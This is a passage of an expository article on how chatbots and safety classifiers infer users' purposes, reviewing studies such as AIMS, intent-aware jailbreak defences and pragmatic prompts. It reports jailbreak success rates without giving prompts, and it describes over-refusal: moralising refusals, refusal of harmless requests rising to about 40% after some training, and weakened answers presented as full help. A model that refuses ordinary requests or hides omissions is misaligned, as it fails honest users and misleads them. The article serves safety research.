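In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion". It acknowledges that harmful instructions create a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Uppaal and colleagues describe a safe completion as one that gives useful help while withholding the details that would enable misuse. The changes listed for the August 2026 version in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as teenagers and questions with false premises.

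In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send a message and to choose the best response across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer. This is similar to weighing exploiters against honest users in the house example, and it also depends on the share of each, which nobody knows.

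Both approaches leave room for partial help, which avoids having to settle the user's purpose. But the kind of partial help matters. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the replies to ambiguous requests by type:

| Type of reply to an ambiguous request | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
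| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were no safer than direct ones. The models may have reserved general answers for the riskiest requests, so the table doesn't prove that the style of answer caused the difference. That is still plausible, because a general account of how something works can show a person with a bad purpose which weaknesses to exploit. For the house message, a general answer would outline what makes a deed binding. A safer answer would explain how the aunt can make a gift that will remain valid if challenged later, starting with getting her own lawyer, because an honest relative can use nearly all of that advice and an exploiter would rather avoid it.

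Users, however, prefer vague answers to flat refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* had 480 people play users with good or bad motives and rate the replies. Answers that seemed cooperative but left out specifics cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the motive hardly affected the ratings. The nine models in the study rarely replied this way. Such answers appeal partly because they don't reveal that anything was left out. Anthropic's constitution rules out this concealment. Claude may help with part of a task, but it should not present a weakened answer as its best effort. Participants playing users with bad motives also reacted well when they got what they asked for, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to how a model should handle a suspicious request.

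Refusals can also hurt users who ask for honest reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined replies from 16 models across 14 kinds of harm and found that the refusals were usually explicit and strongly moralising, softened mainly by the offer of a safer alternative. A nephew worried about his aunt would be told, in effect, that he had asked for something shameful. Models tend to judge requests malicious when people don't, and moralising makes these mistaken refusals more hurtful.

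In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), both users and mental health professionals wanted models to ask a clarifying question before refusing. One professional, discussing a refusal to say where to find methamphetamine, said that in a clinic she would ask what the person was seeking from the drug. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous questions but seldom ask about them unprompted. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions that came without context. Those were ordinary factual questions, so the rate for suspicious requests could differ. Gupta and Tanwisuth raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47% by asking for them in the system prompt, but they defined clarification broadly, so both figures are hard to compare with the 5%.

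Asking "What is the transfer for?" would help the honest nephew get a full answer, but it does much less to stop an exploiter, who can invent a purpose. A better question is one whose honest answer leads to a step an exploiter would want to avoid, such as whether the aunt's solicitor could draft the deed. If the user says yes, the chatbot can explain what to bring to the solicitor, who will meet the aunt and write the binding wording.

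## Training models to state the user's purpose before judging harm

A model that is good at inferring people's purposes may also be good at recognising harm without one ability producing the other, because larger models with better training tend to do better at both. Researchers can get stronger evidence of a causal link by improving a model's inferences about purpose and changing nothing else. If the model then judges harm better, the improved inferences caused the change.

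In an experiment in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal estimate of the user's intent from hostile towards benign. The model's refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size and changes to the model's estimate of the user's gender had no such effect. What a model infers about a user's intent can therefore affect whether it refuses. But the edit made the estimate less accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that a more accurate estimate would lead to better refusals. The edit may also have changed more than intent, because the model's internal direction for intent was very similar to those for three other safety-related attributes.

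Training can make a model's inferences about the user's purpose more accurate, but it usually changes other things too. A model that learns from human descriptions of what users want may also get better labels, practice on hard cases and more room to reason. The most useful experiments compare it with a model that got the same labels, practice and room to reason, but not the descriptions.

### Human descriptions of what users want

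Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *Paved with True Intents*. They trained safety classifiers, models that label a user's message as harmful or safe before a chatbot answers it. Their dataset, AIMS, contains 1,724 human annotations of 1,275 difficult prompts.

The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless messages. The researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of it, then picked prompts from the rest that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students read these prompts without seeing the collection's labels. For each one, they described in one sentence what the user was trying to achieve and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "harmful" or "safe". In one prompt, the user sets a scene with a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and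 asks for shooting tips. The annotator wrote that the user wanted help with aiming in a video game and marked the prompt completely safe.

Ferrao and colleagues compared the descriptions using a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. Two people's descriptions of the same prompt scored 0.62 on average. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.50 against the human ones. The researchers take this to mean that the model often misses what the user wants. Some of the gap may come from style, since all six students followed the same guidelines and had practised on the same 30 prompts.

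The students agreed only moderately about harm, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.55. This is unsurprising because the prompts were chosen for being hard to classify. The students also disagreed with WildGuardMix's labels on 27.5% of the prompts, so a model trained on AIMS could improve because of the new labels rather than the descriptions.

### What an F1 score can hide

Ferrao and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of prompts labelled harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier labels harmful.

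> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A classifier that catches 75 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3 of the harmless ones has a precision of 96%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 0.84. If its developers only lower its threshold for flagging prompts, so that it catches 90 and wrongly flags 10, its F1 rises to 0.90, but its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, measured by d', stays at about 2.56. A higher F1 can therefore mean that a classifier has become better at recognising harm, or only that its threshold suits the test better.

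### Four ways to train on intents

The researchers used AIMS in four training methods:

- **Training on examples.** The model learns to write the human description of the user's intent, followed by the label.
- **Preference optimisation.** The model learns to prefer the human annotation to its own mistaken interpretations of the same prompt. In one version, the mistaken interpretations lead to the wrong label. In the other, the label is right but the interpretation misdescribes what the user wants.
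- **Distillation.** A larger model, which has been given the correct label, writes an explanation for each prompt, and a smaller model learns to produce similar explanations. Some explanations include the human intent, some include an intent that the larger model inferred, and some include none.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, each with reasoning, an intent and a label, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. One version rewards only a correct label in the right format. The other also rewards an intent that agrees with the human one and is of similar length.

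The table shows F1 scores on five outside tests. All the models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B except GPT-5.4 and the distilled model, which is Gemma-3-12B.

| Training | WildGuardTest | XSTest | AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| Examples | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Preferences, wrong label | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
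| Preferences, wrong intent only | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
| Distillation with human intents | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Reward for label | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Reward for label and intent | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

The reported scores for preference optimisation are higher than its typical results because the researchers trained ten models with each version, using a different sample of mistakes each time, and reported the one that did best on separate validation data. On average, the ten models scored 0.795 when the mistakes led to wrong labels and 0.786 when only the intent was wrong, compared with 0.792 before this stage. Examples with the right label but the wrong intent directly test whether understanding the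 user matters, and on average they brought no gain.

The evidence from distillation is also weaker than it first appears. Ferrao and colleagues report that explanations with an intent did better than those without in 9 of 12 pairings of a larger and a smaller model. But they seem to have counted a pairing as a win if either kind of intent, human or machine-written, did best. Even if intents made no difference, one of the two kinds would do better than no intent about two thirds of the time, or in about 8 of the 12 pairings.

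Reinforcement learning gives the clearest comparison, because both versions ask the model to reason and state an intent, and they differ mainly in whether a faithful intent earns a reward. Adding that reward raised the average from 0.818 to 0.836. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847), and they don't account for variation between training runs. Using the same full reward but starting from the model already trained on examples gave an average of 0.826.

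Most of the gain came from XSTest, which includes innocent requests that sound alarming, and ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations. Scores fell slightly on WildGuardTest, where many harmful requests are disguised. The reward may have helped the model recognize innocent users more than it helped it catch dishonest ones.

### The judge of intent

Another model, Gemma-3-27B, decided whether an intent was faithful. On a sample of 100 intents, its decisions about which to reject matched an expert's 74% of the time (a kappa of 0.48), while a second person's matched the expert's 80% of the time (a kappa of 0.60). The expert would have kept 28% of the intents that Gemma rejected.

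These mistakes can't directly inflate the F1 scores, because the outside tests have their own labels, but they make it harder to know what the model learned from the reward. The judge also had instructions to reject any stated intent that made a harmful request look benign or a benign one look harmful, so the reward for a faithful intent was partly a reward for judging harm correctly.

The intents that the models wrote give some idea of what preference optimisation changed. After training on examples, Llama often repeated a prompt's cover story. When one user asked for a lecture about a fictional substance resembling a dangerous toxin, Llama described the request without mentioning the toxin and labelled the prompt safe. After preference optimisation, it mentioned the toxin and labelled the prompt harmful.

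In other cases the model could already state the user's intent without the intent reward. Two versions of Llama described the prompt "Impersonate a data scientist" in identical words, but the version trained on examples labelled it harmful and the one with the reward labelled it safe. The reward seems to have made the label match the stated intent, since better understanding can't explain the improvement.

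### Chatbots that state the purpose before answering

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained chatbots to describe the user's purpose at the start of each reply. They trained the two open models on 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions. They gave a larger model both the disguised and the plain version of each harmful request, and it explained how the two were related and wrote a safe reply. For the ordinary instructions, it wrote a neutral description of the purpose and then a normal answer, so that the chatbots would not learn to treat every purpose as suspect.

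All three chatbots in the study refused every harmful request in the test when a user stated it plainly. The researchers then tried known methods of getting round safety training, five with the open models and three with GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of requests that received a reply rated 10, averaged over the methods.

| Chatbot | No extra training | Ordinary safety training | Prompt to consider intent | Training to state intent |
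|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 62% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77% | 65% | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 71% | 36% | 13% |

The trained chatbots' defenses were less effective in some cases than the averages suggest. One attack method still succeeded against Qwen 49% of the time. On 250 innocent requests from XSTest, the trained versions of Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often than the originals, so the chatbots did not become safer just by refusing more. When asked "How can I smash my exam next week", a trained chatbot interpreted "smash" as doing well, while a chatbot with a different safeguard interpreted the question as being about cheating.

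Other safety training has instead increased refusals of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* examined two methods designed for reasoning models. One raised a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.6% to 36%, and the other raised it to 41%. The model still refused harmful requests more reliably when the harm was stated than when it had to be inferred.

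The table does not isolate the effect of stating a purpose, because the chatbots that learned to state purposes were also trained on disguised harmful requests, while ordinary safety training used only plain ones. Yeo and colleagues ran a closer comparison on the base version of Llama, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The model that learned to state purposes complied with far fewer harmful requests, and refused fewer innocent ones, than a model trained without stated purposes. However, they describe the comparison model's training as similar to ordinary safety training, so that model may not have been trained on disguised requests either.

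After Llama learned to state the user's purpose from ordinary instructions alone, it still complied with many harmful requests. Its compliance fell as the researchers added more disguised examples, and about 60 of them were enough to give it a robust defence.

Another experiment in the study tested the original chatbots without retraining them. The researchers collected disguised requests that had worked on these chatbots and added the purpose that a trained model had inferred for each. With the purpose added, GPT-4.1-mini resisted nearly all of the requests and Llama resisted many more than before, but Qwen improved much less. So GPT-4.1-mini and Llama could use a stated purpose, while Qwen often complied despite it. A control with unrelated added text would make this more convincing, because any addition might make a request fail if it depends on exact wording.

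### Instructions for interpreting veiled insults

Researchers can also guide a model's interpretation with a prompt, without training it. *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language* (Chen and Wang, 2025) tests this on comments from two Chinese social media platforms. One comment uses a word for a cut of beef that sounds like the Chinese word for "man", and implies that men exist to entertain the writer. Writers of such comments hint at the insult so that readers will understand it but the platform's censors will miss it.

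Two specialists in pragmatics classified 4,000 comments, and the researchers kept the 3,097 on which both agreed. The dataset also includes the post each comment replies to. The models had to say whether each comment was toxic towards women, toxic towards men, opposed to toxicity or not toxic.

Chen and Wang started with six steps based on Relevance Theory, an account of how listeners look for the interpretation that makes a remark relevant. The first two steps made the models less accurate, so the researchers dropped them and revised the rest. The final prompt asks the model to:

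1. explain any metaphors and words with special meanings;
2. explain what the comment literally means;
3. identify anything in it that conflicts with gender equality;
4. decide whether it discriminates;
5. choose an answer.

| Model | No guidance | General step-by-step reasoning | Safety rules | Pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% | 47% | 62% | 69% |
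| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 45% | 52% | 52% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 55% | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 54% | 59% | 56% |

In tests on five models, all now old, the steps improved the accuracy of the four ordinary models by 12 to 20 percentage points. General step-by-step reasoning made two of those four worse. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model, hardly changed.

Because 69% of the comments were not toxic, a program that always answered "not toxic" would have done better than every model without guidance. With the pragmatic steps, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 beat that program. The models must have mislabeled many harmless comments without guidance, so some of the improvement may come from a general shift toward labeling comments harmless.

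The third step also specifies which standard the model should apply. Safety rules, which supply a standard but no method of interpretation, improved all five models, though usually by much less. Chen and Wang's results suggest that interpretation helped, but testing the prompt without its reference to gender equality would show how much.

Two later studies extend this approach. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a short form of pragmatic inference worked best on openly toxic language, while a longer form worked best on indirect bias. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) used chains of pragmatic inference for moral reasoning. It did not test what each step contributed, and it left disguised harmful requests to future work.

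### Telling a model what the user implies

Spelling out an implied purpose can also improve harmless conversations. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that implied a wish for information, a wish for guidance or a feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" implies a wish for guidance. Five models answered each message with and without a short description of what that type of user wants.

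In the main experiment, 84 people rated the replies from 1 to 5. The description raised relevance ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the type of message, and quality ratings by 0.1 to 0.4. In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. This figure is weak evidence about typical replies, because the researchers drew the ten pairs from cases where ratings had differed by more than two points.

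Hota and Jokinen told the models which type of message they were answering, so the models did not have to infer anything. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their study as a test of prompting. The study shows that models can use an implied purpose to give people more of what they want, which is a benefit only when the purpose is harmless.

### Purpose, reasoning or better labels

Ferrao and colleagues ran several further comparisons that help separate these explanations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also did so in *DT-Guard*, where they trained a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters on about 812,000 examples. The comparisons use different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

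| Study | Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | Replace the original labels with the students' labels | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Then add the students' intents | 0.811 | 0.822 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Train on intents and labels instead of labels alone | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Have an untrained model reason before it gives a label | 0.631 | 0.687 |
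| Ferrao and colleagues | Have an untrained model reason before it gives an intent and a label | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| Liu and colleagues | Add categories of intent to the training labels | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| Liu and colleagues | Then add written reasoning to the training | 0.863 | 0.831 |

Better labels explain part of the benefit of AIMS. In the first two rows, they contributed as much as the intents. The third row is the best evidence that the intents help, because both models learned from the same prompts and labels. The researchers used these test prompts to choose each model's training settings, but they tried the same range of settings for both.

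The model in that row also wrote a sentence before choosing a label, and writing any sentence may have helped. Extra reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, because it helped an untrained model that gave only a label but added nothing once the model was stating an intent. The content of reasoning probably matters more than its length, especially since longer thinking can make models read words like "some" more literally.

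Liu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about purpose than their terms suggest. Their three categories of intent are "normal", "risky" and "attack", and they define "risky" as unsafe content without attack techniques. A model that learns these categories learns little about why someone sent a message. The drop after adding reasoning is also hard to interpret, because the model was trained to reason but had to answer without reasoning in the test. In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about 163,000 queries with safety labels, safer rewrites and reasoning about intent. They combined all three in training, so nobody can tell how much the reasoning about intent contributed.

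Explanations can also help without mentioning the user's purpose. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained base models on replies to harmful requests and varied only how the replies explained the problem. Some explanations named the harmful act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and others referred to "this kind of behavior". Compared with vague explanations, specific ones raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 63% to 75%. They also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 2–3% to 4–5%. These rates imply that the model mainly became less ready to refuse, while its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones barely changed. Similar training on intents could produce the same shift, and an F1 score would not reveal it.

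### Hinted, unmentioned and concealed purposes

None of these studies reports separate results for hinted, unmentioned and concealed purposes. The closest evidence on hinted purposes comes from Chen and Wang's work on veiled insults, where the pragmatic steps helped models work out what a writer was implying. Stating the purpose might also help with the user who wants "nothing that would make her stop and ask questions", because the model would have to put the hint into words. The request would then be closer to an openly harmful one, which models refuse more reliably.

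AIMS is less informative about unmentioned purposes. WildGuardMix marks 70.1% of its prompts as adversarial, which usually means that the user has framed the request with a story, a role or a claim about research. A model can learn to set this framing aside, but that leaves it with what the user is asking for, not why. Under their instructions, the student annotators likewise had to identify what information or output the user wanted, without assuming any motive beyond what the text supported. A student who followed these instructions might describe the house message as "get wording that makes a house transfer binding". That description is accurate and harmless, but it leaves out why the user wants the wording.

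The same limit applies to concealed purposes. Yeo and colleagues' chatbots learned to recover a harmful request from a disguised version of it, taught by a larger model that had seen the plain version. If an exploiter leaves out the aunt and asks only about binding wording, the chatbot has no plain version to recover, because the request was never disguised.

Requiring a single purpose also makes it hard for a model to express doubt. Under the invented figures for the house message, the user has a 9% chance of being an exploiter, so the most likely purpose is innocent. A model that must state the user's purpose in one sentence will either leave out the risk or accuse someone who is probably honest. AIMS reduced the students' four levels of harm to two, which removed the information a model would need to express this doubt.

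To build a dataset of unstated purposes, researchers could ask annotators to list several reasons why someone might send a message and estimate how likely each one is. They could train one copy of a model on these lists and another on equally long notes about something else, such as the relevant law, with the same prompts and labels for both. They could then test both copies on new matched messages, some from users who handle a relative's paperwork and some from users who plan to exploit a relative. If the copy trained on the lists had the higher d', neither better labels nor extra writing could explain the difference.
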